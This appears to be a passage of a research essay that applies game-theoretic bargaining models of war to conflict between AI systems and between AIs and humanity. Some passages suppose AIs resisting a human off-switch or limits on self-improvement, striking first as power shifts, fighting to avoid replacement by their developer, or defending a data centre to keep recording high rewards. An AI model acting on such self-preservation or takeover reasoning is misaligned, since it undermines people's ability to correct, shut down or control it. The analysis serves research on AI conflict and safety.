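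In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Both would prefer a limited war, but holding back makes sense for each side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without a shared idea of where to stop, neither may be confident enough. This argument is mainly about how badly a war would escalate, but an obvious agreement would also help two parties trying to avoid a war, because they too have many possible agreements to choose from.

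One of Goldstein's remedies is to make AIs more like people, by giving them physical bodies, a territory of their own or similar ways of analysing data. If this reasoning also applies between AIs, it conflicts with the argument from complementary demands, which favours differences between them.

The two arguments conflict only partly. Complementary demands require AIs to want different resources, while accurate predictions and shared focal points require them to think in similar ways. Two copies of one model could have both advantages if one ran a shipping network and the other proved theorems. Each could predict the other's reasoning by examining its own, and they would mostly need different resources. The worst combination would be two AIs that reason differently and want the same chips.

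Developers who use different data and methods may produce AIs that differ in both their goals and their reasoning, while AIs from a single developer may be alike in both. Goldstein also suggests that AIs that think differently may be desirable because they might find it harder to unite against humanity. If he is right about misjudgement, they might also be more likely to fight each other.

How much this matters between AIs depends on how well they reason. Fearon points out that perfectly rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, however complicated the question is. Differences in reasoning therefore cause wars only if at least one side is less than perfectly rational. Very capable AIs might come closer to perfect rationality than governments do, even if they had little else in common, which would leave secrets as the main problem.

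### Proving it

The most hopeful answer is that AIs could prove things about themselves that states can't. If B could show A its code, A wouldn't have to trust B's claims.

In some situations, the ability to prove private information is enough to get it disclosed. Suppose A would offer B better terms if B proved its costs were low. If B has the lowest possible costs, it has the most to gain, so it provides proof. A therefore assumes that a silent B has higher costs and demands more from it. This gives a B with the next-lowest costs a reason to provide proof too, and so on, until A treats silence as an admission of the highest costs. Economists call this unravelling.

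Disclosure doesn't work in the original worked case, because A makes a final demand and would use any proof to take everything it could. If B's costs are 0.05, it expects 0.45 from war. If it proved those costs, A would demand 0.55, leaving B with the same 0.45. If B's costs are 0.30, it settles for 0.35 when A is uncertain, but would get only 0.20 if A knew the truth. So B never gains by proving its costs, whatever they are, and at many cost levels it loses. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines such situations in general and finds that a party can end up worse off merely because it can disclose.

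A could solve this by promising in advance to split the savings from peace evenly with any B that proved its costs. No B would do worse than before, and a B with low costs would do better. A's average payoff would fall only from 0.556 to 0.550, and the risk of war would fall from 37.5 per cent to zero. If A kept 53 per cent of the savings, both sides would gain on average. But this works only if B is sure that A will keep its promise after seeing the proof.

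*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how programs could disclose information only if the other side promises not to exploit it. In the paper's example, a country is unsure how strong its rival is. Its inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point in the rival's defences, which the country could then attack. A strong rival may therefore refuse the inspection, and the two may fight a war that the inspection would have prevented.

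Their solution is for each party to hand its decisions to a program that can examine the other party's program. Each program reveals its party's secrets and carries out the agreement only if the other program will do the same. Otherwise it punishes the other party and reveals nothing to that party. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure while being punished, including outcomes that waste nothing. The proof shows that peace is one stable result, but the parties still have to settle on the same stable result.

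They describe these abilities as "inaccessible to current systems" and present the result as an upper limit on cooperation. Clifton suggests that advanced AIs could get closer to this limit by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what a bargain required. He also gives reasons why they might not. AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build more transparent successors. Building those successors might take so long that a rival could get ahead. And a complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that the only way to determine it is to run simulations that take a great deal of computing power.

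Proof can also mislead, because a system might run many tests on itself and show its rival only the reassuring ones. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find that evidence can become less persuasive when the audience doesn't know how many further tests the sender could run without disclosing the results. Even a true statement can be manipulative. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a player truthfully reveals how it would respond to one of a cautious opponent's moves. This persuades the opponent to make that move and raises the revealing player's payoff from 2 to 3.

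Even if B showed A its code, A might not be able to tell what B would do. Goldstein points out that an AI's plans emerge from training and aren't written by its developers, so people have little insight into how it will achieve its goals. A rival AI might be better at examining a model's internal workings, but it would usually have much less access to them than the developer does. Verifiable disclosure is therefore still a research goal, and a peaceful multipolar AI world couldn't yet rely on it.

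Complementary demands could make the task easier, because A and B need only enough evidence to be confident that A has much more use for X than B does, not full knowledge of each other's goals. Records of what each system has bought and sold might provide that evidence. Strength is harder to deduce from these records, especially if it depends on a method of attack that works only while it stays secret.

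## Prizes that cannot be divided

Even if A and B each know how strong the other is and what it wants, they may still fail to agree if the prize is indivisible, meaning that it loses most of its value when shared. In the one-prize model with p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 48 and 68 per cent than fight. If one side must get everything, no such split is available, and the side that would get nothing prefers to fight.

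Some prizes, such as a rocket needed to reach orbit, are physically indivisible. Others are indivisible because of a rule, such as a constitution that allows only one monarch. Others could easily be divided, but the parties value them only as a whole, as believers may value a holy city. Rules are probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove. A country can have two heads of state at once, for example, as Andorra has since the thirteenth century.

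An indivisible prize doesn't always lead to war. *Applications*, a set of 2023 lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the rule that war follows if the prize is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range. This fits Fearon's example, where fighting costs each person $20 and neither would fight for a prize worth less than $40. But the rule can fail when one side is much weaker. If the prize is worth $100 and the weaker side has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, it would lose $10 on average by fighting at the same cost, so it does better to give up the prize.

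### Paying one side to give up the prize

Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can gain on another. It can also accept money, as France and Russia did when they sold Louisiana and Alaska to the United States. In 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the United States and Spain went to war that year anyway.

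Complementary demands make such deals easier. In the two-resource example, the best agreement gives all of X to A and all of Y to B, so neither resource has to be split.

Suppose A and B are bargaining over one indivisible prize and one divisible resource, which together are worth 1 to each of them. They are equally strong, and war would reduce the value of everything by a fifth, so each expects 0.4 from fighting. A values the prize at 0.9 and the resource at 0.1. The table shows how much of the resource B would need in exchange for giving up the prize, and what A would have left.

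| Value of the prize to B | Value of the resource to B | Share of the resource B needs | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 57% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than there is | No deal |

Only one party has to be willing to give up the prize in exchange for the other resource, so A can value the prize very highly as long as B doesn't. Their preferences don't have to differ. If both valued the prize at 0.5, one could take the prize and the other the resource, and each would do better than by fighting. Complementary demands help because they make it more likely that at least one party cares enough about everything else to give up the prize.

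No share of the resource is enough to make either AI give up the prize if both value it at more than 0.6. When both value it at 0.9, whoever gives it up gets at most 0.1, a quarter of what it expects from war. This deadlock depends on the two being fairly equal in strength. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth only 0.08 to B, and B would give up the prize for 80 per cent of the resource. Near-equals have the most to gain from peace in many of the earlier examples, but they are also the most likely to fight over a prize that neither will trade away.

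### Drawing lots

Even when no payment is enough, both sides would still prefer Powell's lottery to war, as long as each side's chance in the draw equals its chance of winning a war. His argument covers any way of fighting, because every fight gives the prize to each side with some probability and destroys something. He therefore thinks the real obstacle is that the loser may not honour the draw. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result but could still expect 0.48 from fighting. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the expense of a court case but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

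An AI system that could bind itself to accept the result would have a remedy that states lack, though this argument depends on several conditions.

The parties have to be able to draw lots. Clifton agrees that two countries fighting over a holy site would need some way to make the loser concede, but he also lists an indivisible prize that the parties cannot randomise over as a separate cause of conflict. If A and B can neither pay each other enough nor draw lots, there may be no available agreement that both prefer to fighting, in which case the war would not be a failure of bargaining.

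Computers should be able to hold the draw easily. A and B could each choose a number, exchange the numbers in encrypted form and then reveal the keys. A would get the prize if the sum is odd, and B would get it if the sum is even. But whichever system reveals its key last learns the result first, and it can refuse to reveal the key if it has lost. A party might also object to using a draw at all, as a believer might think it sacrilege to stake a shrine on a coin toss. War is a gamble too, however, so such an objection is a reason to fight only if it concerns something besides the risk of losing.

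A and B also have to agree roughly on each side's chance of winning a war. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 from fighting and wants at least a 56 per cent chance in the draw, which is impossible because the two chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Drawing lots doesn't resolve such disagreements, and Powell deliberately leaves them out of his model.

Finally, the draw has to settle everything the war would. In Powell's model, war eliminates the loser. If A wants to eliminate B as well as win the prize, winning a draw for the prize alone is worth less to A than winning the war. An equivalent draw would require the loser to disarm or shut itself down, and a system with a good chance of winning a fight would have little reason to comply.

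Payments can make a draw easier to keep even when they can't replace it. Suppose A and B both value the prize at 0.9 and agree that the loser of an even draw will get the whole resource. Each expects 0.5 from this agreement and 0.4 from war. But the loser gets only 0.1 from the resource, so it would gain 0.3 by fighting. If both valued the prize at 0.65, the loser would get 0.35 and gain only 0.05 by fighting, so a small penalty for breaking the agreement would deter the loser.

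If B valued the prize at 0.65 while A still valued it at 0.9, they would hardly need the draw. B would accept the whole resource and an 8 per cent chance of the prize, and A's expected value would be about 0.83.

Experiments with people suggest that draws can work better than the theory predicts. In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and colleagues (2014) let pairs of players either fight a costly contest over an indivisible prize or flip a fair coin for it. Their model predicts that players of similar strength will choose the coin and that a much stronger player will prefer to fight. With d = 0.2, for example, A should refuse a fair coin once its chance of winning a war exceeds 62.5 per cent, which is why Powell's draw is weighted. In the experiments, the coin reduced conflict between similar players but did not eliminate it. It also reduced conflict between very unequal players,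 which the model did not predict.

*Commitment problems in conflict resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2015) reports a related experiment in which the result of the procedure was not binding, so the loser could still start a fight. People often accepted the result anyway. Groups that had chosen to use the procedure kept to it more reliably, but only when joining had cost them something. This is weak evidence about AI systems. The players may have accepted the result because they thought it was fair, and an AI might not share that attitude or might abandon it when the stakes were much higher.

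### How places come to seem indivisible

People fight over holy places and homelands for generations, even though they could usually settle these disputes with payments or by drawing lots. Fearon thinks the reason usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the prize itself. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but this would have violated so many conventions that it was unworkable. Nationalism has also made it harder for leaders to trade land than it was for rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. AI systems may have no voters to satisfy, but some will act for governments that do.

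The parties' beliefs about a territory may matter more than whether they could physically divide it. *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (Toft, 2001) argues that negotiations between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over its territory and the state regards that territory as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds, and very unlikely if neither does.

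Such beliefs can develop during the bargaining. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), a study of disputes such as those over Jerusalem and Kashmir, the political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that the way each side justifies its claim can make territory appear indivisible. Negotiators choose justifications to gain an advantage, but some make it impossible for either side to accept the other's claim as legitimate. Ron Hassner, whose work Powell summarises, argues that the longer a dispute over a territory lasts, the more people see the territory as indivisible.

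AI systems could create the same problem for themselves, because a system that claims a prize is indivisible can get more of it. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and war would destroy a fifth of a prize they could divide. A says that any share below 60 per cent would be useless to it. If B believes this, it will accept the remaining 40 per cent, which is as much as it expects from war, and A will do better than with an even split. But if A says it needs 70 per cent, B will prefer to fight.

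A might also make its claim true. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes AIs that credibly commit in advance never to accept less than a certain share. Such a commitment may make a perfectly divisible prize effectively indivisible.

### What AI systems might be unable to share

Control of a decisive technology is the most worrying case. Suppose a new program would let its owner disable any rival's defences. A and B could both have a copy, but the program is valuable to each largely because the other doesn't have it. A could offer B other resources in exchange for giving up its copy, but could later use the program to take them back. If they drew lots, the winner could disable the loser's defences. They might do better to agree that both will have the program or that neither will.

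The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers a similar contest between states. It argues that indivisibility is an unconvincing cause of war, because the states could draw lots for the prize, and that their inability to make reliable agreements is a greater danger.

Goldstein discusses two possible disputes between people and AIs, over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power towards the AIs. Neither prize is strictly indivisible, though. An agreement could cap the computing power used for self-improvement at any level, and an off-switch could require keys from several parties. But every compromise changes who would win a later fight, so the stronger side may not keep to it.

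Final authority over shared infrastructure also looks indivisible. If two AIs depend on the same power grid, one of them may need to make the final decision in an emergency, when waiting for both to agree could cause a blackout. They could still take turns, divide the grid by region or build a third system to run it. DiGiovanni lists the contents of a model spec, a document that sets out how an AI should behave, for a jointly trained successor among the things that AIs might bargain over. This could turn the single question of who is in charge into many smaller ones. If one AI cared most about avoiding blackouts and the other about cheap electricity at night, each could get the rules that mattered most to it.

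An AI's goal might also require all or nearly all of a resource. Suppose A wants to run a computation that needs 70 per cent of the world's computing power, and anything less is worthless to it. B values computing power in proportion to how much it gets. The two are equally strong, and war would destroy a fifth of the computing power. A would still have enough if it won, so war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.4 to B, where 1 is the value of having all the computing power. They can't simply divide it, because giving A its 70 per cent would leave B with 30 per cent, which is less than B expects from war. But both would prefer war to be replaced by a lottery that gave A its 70 per cent with a probability of, say, two thirds and otherwise gave B everything.

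If A needed 90 per cent, it would have no reason to fight, because even a victory would leave it with too little. A destructive war is a poor way to pursue a goal that requires nearly all of something intact. Such goals may also be uncommon, because an AI with linear values gets something from any share, and one with satiable values needs only a small share.

Barnett sees no good reason to expect indivisible prizes to cause war between people and AIs. One critic, who is much less optimistic about negotiation, agrees because both sides' preferences will probably be flexible enough. That seems right for most resources, but people need a minimum amount of land, food and energy to survive. Half of that minimum is worth much less than half as much to them, so the minimum behaves like an indivisible prize. If an AI would not concede that much, people might have little to lose by fighting, even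 if they were very unlikely to win. Two AIs of similar strength are less likely to face this problem, since each could usually bargain for far more than it needed to keep running.

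## Agreements that one side would later break

A lottery over an indivisible prize works only if the loser accepts the result, and agreements to divide a prize also depend on both sides keeping them. Even if A and B know each other's strength and wants exactly and can split every resource as finely as they like, they may still fight because one of them will later have reason to break any agreement they reach.

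Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to a large, fast shift in power. Suppose A is stronger than B today but expects B to overtake it. B would probably lose a war now, so it is willing to give up a great deal to avoid one. But it can hand over only what exists now, and once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep a promise to be generous later. If B's concessions today and A's likely share later are together worth less to A than a war today, A attacks while it still has the advantage, which political scientists call a preventive war.

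### A party that expects to grow weaker

Suppose A and B divide the world's resources in two rounds, and both value each round's resources at 1. A's chance of winning a war is 90 per cent in the first round but only 30 per cent in the second. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner of a first-round war takes what survives in both rounds. Such a war is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to A and 0.16 to B.

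If A and B have the same tastes, both would do better by agreeing that A gets three quarters of everything in each round, which is worth 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B in total. But B would break this agreement in the second round, because it could then expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting and only 0.25 from the agreement.

A's decision therefore depends on what it could get from a new bargain in the second round. War would then be worth 0.24 to A and 0.56 to B, and peace would save the remaining 0.20. If they split that saving equally, A gets 0.34. Even if B gives A everything in the first round, peace is worth only 1.34 to A, so A fights.

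Complementary demands can change this result. Suppose A values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.1, and B has the opposite tastes. In the second round, the Nash solution still gives X to A and Y to B, even though B is now much stronger.

| Tastes and second-round bargain | Most A can get in round 1 | What A gets in round 2 | Total | War now | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, equal split of the saving | 1 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 1.44 | War |
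| Complementary demands, Nash solution | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.44 | Peace |
| Complementary demands, B takes all the gains | 1 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.44 | War |

In the second case, B doesn't have to make a special concession in the first round, because each system receives 1.8 if A gets X and B gets Y in both rounds. Under Nash's rule, A can be persuaded to keep the peace if each system puts at least 59 per cent of its weight on its favourite resource, so the demands don't have to be strongly complementary.

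In the third case, B can make a final offer in the second round that leaves A no better off than war would. A then gets only about 27 per cent of X. Because A foresees this, it attacks in the first round, and B ends up with an expected 0.16, so B is harmed by its own later bargaining strength. To prevent the war, B would have to leave A with at least 0.44 in the second round, or about half of X, and A would have to be sure of this in advance. Complementary demands therefore avert a preventive war only if the weakening side can expect to keep some of the gains from trade.

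The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose there are three rounds, A and B have the same tastes, and they split any savings from peace equally. War at the outset is worth 2.16 to A. If A's chance of winning drops to 30 per cent in the second round and stays there, peace is worth at most 1.68 to A, so A fights. If the chance instead drops to 65 per cent in the second round and 30 per cent in the third, peace is worth up to 2.24, more than war, because B can make another large concession in the second round, while A is still strong enough to insist on it.

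Powell shows that an advantage to attacking first has a similar effect, because a party that chooses to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. A first strike is then worth 0.52 to each, and if they have the same tastes, no division can give both that much. If their demands are complementary, each gets 0.9 from peace, whereas a first strike would be worth only 0.8 even if it always succeeded. A could still attack out of fear, since the victim of a first strike expects only 0.28, but striking first would be better for A only if it thought B was more than about 61 per cent likely to attack.

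Maintaining peace can also take too many resources. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each must spend a fixed share of its resources on defence for as long as the other exists. If they have the same tastes, each does better by fighting once defence takes more than 20 per cent of what it owns, because the winner can stop spending resources on defence. If each already has its favourite resource, the threshold is about 56 per cent.

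Complementary demands do less to prevent conflict when the power shift happens within one of the parties. In Powell's example, a faction that controls a state may choose war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose the ruling faction gets nine tenths of whatever its state wins and the other faction gets the rest. The ruling faction has a 30 per cent chance of keeping power in peace and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. If the state would win nine wars in ten and the whole prize is worth 1, war is worth 0.59 to the ruling faction, while even a peaceful gift of the whole prize would be worth only 0.34. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it with a model that had other goals might be in a similar position, and its rival could do little to reassure it.

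### How fast the balance could change

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large power shifts between AI systems and humanity. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. He thinks sudden jumps may be among the most dangerous changes. People would have reason to attack before AIs overtook them, and AIs that foresaw this would have reason to attack first. One of his remedies is to cap improvements in AI capabilities.

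The danger is greater when power shifts quickly. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or compromise with its rival. With fewer alternatives, the declining side is more likely to use force.

Goldstein's argument applies less directly to conflict between AIs, because rapid progress shifts power between two AIs only if one improves faster than the other. People can't upgrade their abilities the way developers upgrade models, but a rival AI might be able to keep up. If leads between AIs are short, a lasting power shift is less likely, but a leader might have an incentive to act before its lead disappears.

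A lead in general ability doesn't show how likely a model is to win a war, either. A more capable model might be only slightly better at attacking a rival's data centres, or it might find a weakness that decides the war.

### When the prize is a source of power

So far we have assumed that B could hand over resources in the first round without affecting who would win a later fight. This is unrealistic for computing power and energy, which help an AI fight as well as pursue almost any other goal. If B gives A more computing power in the first round, A may be able to demand still more later.

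Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that a concession is often not too dangerous to make, even when it strengthens the other side in later bargaining. In his model, one state repeatedly proposes a new division of territory, and the other either accepts it or fights. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. If small transfers change that chance only slightly, the two never fight. Instead, one of them gives up territory in a series of small concessions, a process known as "salami tactics".

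Suppose A and B each hold half of the world's computing power, and A's chance of winning a war equals its share. B values each round nine tenths as much as the one before, and a war would cause it a loss equal to a fifth of the value of owning everything for ever. A can then demand another 2 per cent of the total in every round. B accepts each time because fighting would leave it no better off. After 25 rounds, B has nothing left. If computing power had no effect on who would win, A could demand an extra 20 per cent of the total at once, but B would keep the other 30 per cent permanently.

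How far this process goes depends on how much extra resources improve a party's chance of winning. Fearon finds that if they make little difference when the two sides are roughly equal, most starting positions lead to a stable and fairly even division. If they make a large difference, the weaker side eventually loses all or nearly all of what it has. It is hard to say which is more likely for AIs. A small advantage in computing power might let one system find flaws in the other's software first, but it might achieve little against a well-defended rival.

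War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power. Fearon's examples include crossing a river or mountain range that protects a country. For an AI, the jump might come from gaining the last power station it needs to train a far more capable successor. Prizes that come only in large units can have the same effect, since an AI might have to hand over a whole data centre or nothing.

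In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can lead to war if the parties are patient enough and one of them would rather fight than accept the present division. Powell points out that this is because the model gives war a fixed cost, which becomes negligible compared with a long enough future. If war instead destroys a share d of all future benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. With d = 0.2, that is 25 percentage points, and Powell doubts that so large a jump is common. But if an AI could capture its rival's hardware almost intact, so that d was 0.05, a jump of just over 5 points would be enough.

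Complementary demands make this problem easier in one way and harder in another. Suppose X is computing power, and A's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of X. A wants X for its own sake, B mostly wants Y, and each starts with half of both. Both would prefer that A have all of X and B have all of Y. But the swap would leave B unable to defend itself. If A could defeat B while destroying less than a tenth of all resources, A would gain by taking Y as well.

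Over three rounds, keeping half of everything is worth 1.5 to B. The swap is worth 2.7 if A leaves B alone, but only 0.9 if A takes Y after the first round. B should therefore refuse the swap unless it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that A will leave it alone. If B refuses, both sides lose the gains that would have made war so unattractive, though the refusal doesn't cause a war by itself. B might avoid the problem by keeping the computers and selling A the use of them, so that it could cut off A's access if A attacked.

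The problem is easier to solve if B can give up a source of power that it doesn't otherwise want. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't agree to become less powerful. In his basic model, states can trade weapons and other military resources separately from the things they value, and war never occurs, however fast power would otherwise shift. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, five countries limited their navies, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

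B could do the same in the two-round example. If it limited its growth so that A still had a 42.5 per cent chance of winning in the second round, A could get 0.44 in that round even if their tastes were identical. B could then secure peace by giving A everything in the first round, and would get 0.56 in the second, compared with 0.16 from a war. Such a limit would have to be easy to inspect and hard to reverse quickly. Destroying a battleship meets both conditions, but an AI might be able to hide an improvement to its software or copy a deleted program back from storage.

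Chadefaux also shows that this solution can fail when the same resource provides both power and benefits. A country may be unwilling to give up economic growth to reassure its neighbours, and an AI may be unwilling to give up computing power it wants for its own goals. In such cases, even Fearon's peaceful result can break down if the two sides differ in patience. A patient party that expects to grow weaker wants large concessions now to protect its future position, but an impatient rival that is growing stronger may value its present share too much to make them.

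### Wars fought to delay defeat

Unequal patience can cause a war even when power never shifts. This is a problem for the argument that complementary demands make conflict less likely, because differences in patience are normally a reason to trade. But in such a trade, the impatient party has to deliver its side of the bargain after receiving most of what it wanted.

*Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) models this problem with a war that takes time. A and B dispute a resource that provides benefits in every period. If they fight, the war lasts T periods, during which A holds a share q of the resource and B holds the rest. A then wins the whole resource with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Each period of fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B.

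The discount factors δ_A and δ_B, which lie between 0 and 1, measure patience. A values a benefit one period from now at δ_A times the same benefit today. Raising δ_A to the power T gives the weight that A places on everything after the war, and the remaining 1 − δ_A^T is the weight it places on the period of fighting. The same applies to B. A permanent division that both prefer to war, or like at least as much, exists only if

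(1 − δ_A^T)c_A + (1 − δ_B^T)c_B ≥ (δ_A^T − δ_B^T)(p − q)

The left side adds up each party's losses from fighting, weighted by how much that party cares about the period in which they occur. The right side is large when A is much more patient than B and would probably win, but holds little of the resource during the war.

Suppose δ_A^T = 0.9 and δ_B^T = 0.2. If the war lasts ten years, A discounts the future by about 1 per cent a year and B by about 15 per cent. Let p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and both costs be 0.1. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the right side is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so A and B fight.

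A will probably win and cares mostly about what happens afterwards, so it won't accept a permanent share below 0.81. B will probably lose, but it would first have nine tenths of the resource for ten years, so it won't accept less than 0.66. These demands add up to 1.47, so no permanent split of the resource can satisfy both.

A temporary division would suit both of them better. If B kept nine tenths for ten years and then peacefully handed over all but a tenth, the agreement would be worth 0.82 to A and 0.74 to B, which is more than either would get from a war. But after the ten years, B would rather start a war and keep its share for another ten. A knows this, so it attacks now. Spaniel and colleagues show that the problem can persist even if the parties can renegotiate during the war.

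They compare this with the Sri Lankan civil war. The Tamil Tigers eventually lost, but by fighting they governed their own territory for more than two decades. An AI that wanted to keep its original data centre running and recording high rewards might make a similar choice. If it cared mainly about the next few months, a doomed defence that lasted a year could be better than a settlement that left it with half its machines.

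Several conditions rule out this kind of war. The parties always have an acceptable division if they are equally patient, if A's share during the fighting equals its chance of victory, or if war would end immediately or never end. A war between AIs might be over in minutes if it took place entirely in software, which would leave B little to gain by stalling. It could last much longer if the attacker had to capture guarded buildings and power stations.

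The danger also depends on when each party receives what it wants. Two AIs that want different planets can take possession at the same time. If one AI wants computing power this year and another wants it ten years from now, their demands are equally complementary, but the second has to wait and trust the first. The agreement is much safer if the first AI can give the second control of something durable at the outset, such as future power stations that the first has no use for yet.

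### Could AIs bind themselves?

States have trouble making credible promises partly because no higher authority can enforce them. AIs may have options that states lack. Clifton suggests that they could let rivals inspect copies of them to check what commitments they had made. If A could see that B's program contained an instruction to leave A with half of X in the second round, and that B couldn't remove it, A would no longer need to attack in the first round.

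Inspecting B gives A less assurance if B can change itself afterwards. A would also need to know that the copy it inspected matched the system controlling B's resources, and that B had no other system ready to replace it. More ambitiously, A and B could build a joint successor and hand over everything they own to it. That would leave no rivals who could demand better terms later.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to two companies' choice between trading and merging. Companies that trade must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and may miss good deals because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers act in the owners' interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because two AIs could create a third to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate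 at low cost* similarly predicts that AIs will cooperate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their goals.

In Scott Alexander's story, quoted in *Value handshakes*, the paperclip and thumbtack systems could replace themselves with a successor that pursues both goals in proportion to each system's chance of winning a war. If the paperclip system had a 60 per cent chance, the successor would aim for 60 per cent paperclips and 40 per cent thumbtacks. This would avoid the war. The successor could also use each resource for whichever product it suited best, without trade, and present a united front to a third party.

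The parents would have to specify that mix carefully. Suppose paperclips and thumbtacks need the same amount of steel, and the successor maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks. It would make only paperclips, because each unit of steel would add more to that total as paperclips. To get the intended result, the parents would have to tell it to divide the steel 60–40 or to draw lots.

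Complementary demands make the successor much easier to design. In the two-resource example, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities will give X to A and Y to B as long as A's weight is between 10 and 90 per cent. The parents could therefore disagree widely about their relative strength and still be content with the same successor, and a small error in the weights would do no harm.

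Disagreements about facts complicate agreements further. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who jointly build a machine but have different beliefs about the world. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. The paper proves that a machine with such a policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must give more priority over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

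In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet, although one of them will get nothing. A machine that gave Alice and Bob fixed priorities could not match this result.

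The shift in priorities can become very large. Suppose a successor starts by giving A and B equal weight, and A keeps assigning a 60 per cent probability to events that B considers 50 per cent likely. Each time such an event occurs, A's weight rises by a factor of 1.2 relative to B's. After ten of them, A has about 86 per cent of the weight. After thirteen it has more than 90 per cent, so the successor gives A Y as well as X.

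B would accept these terms at the start because it expects its predictions to be more accurate. Once it began losing, it would want to stop the process, just as the loser of a lottery might want to fight. A joint successor therefore solves the commitment problem only if neither parent can later take back control. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. He leaves open how to get them to report their beliefs honestly and how to ensure that each does at least as well as it would without an agreement.

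To build any such successor, the two AIs would have to be able to give it the goals they intend, which Goldstein describes as an unsolved problem for human developers. Powerful AIs might be better at this, but both would have to be confident that the successor served them, and each would have reason to hide a flaw that favoured its own side. They would also have to transfer their resources safely. If B handed over its weapons first, A could keep its own and attack. Many small, simultaneous transfers would reduce that risk, provided no single transfer changed the balance of power much.

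The obstacles to disclosure that Clifton identifies also apply to commitment. Early AIs may lack the time or the ability to bind themselves, and some promises may take too much computing power to check.

A and B will probably have the least time to arrange a binding commitment when they most need one. If power shifts slowly, they have time to build a joint successor, but they can also manage with a series of ordinary concessions. Concessions are inadequate when the shift is sudden, and there is then little time to build anything. AIs may eventually be much better than states at keeping agreements, but they may not be better during the first few years in which they could fight.

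Clifton warns that a modest improvement in AIs' ability to make credible commitments could increase the losses from conflict, because a system that can credibly promise to keep the peace may also be able to make credible threats. Even perfect credibility would not prevent two systems from committing themselves to incompatible demands.

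## How different wants can help threats and alliances

Complementary demands can make conflict worse. They can make threats easier to carry out, because each side can destroy what the other values most while losing little that it wants. They can also make it easier for two AIs to join forces against a third.

### Destroying what only the other side wants

In the two-resource example, A values all of X at 0.9 and all of Y at 0.1, and B has the opposite values. If A destroyed half of Y, the most A could win would fall by 0.05 and the most B could win would fall by 0.45. The table compares this with a case in which both value X and Y equally.

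| | Same, evenly weighted tastes | Complementary demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to A of burning half of Y | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Cost to B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Total cost to A if B then burns half of X | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A threat is easier to believe if the AI making it would lose little by carrying it out. With complementary demands, A would lose only a fifth as much by carrying out its threat, and would do nearly twice as much harm.

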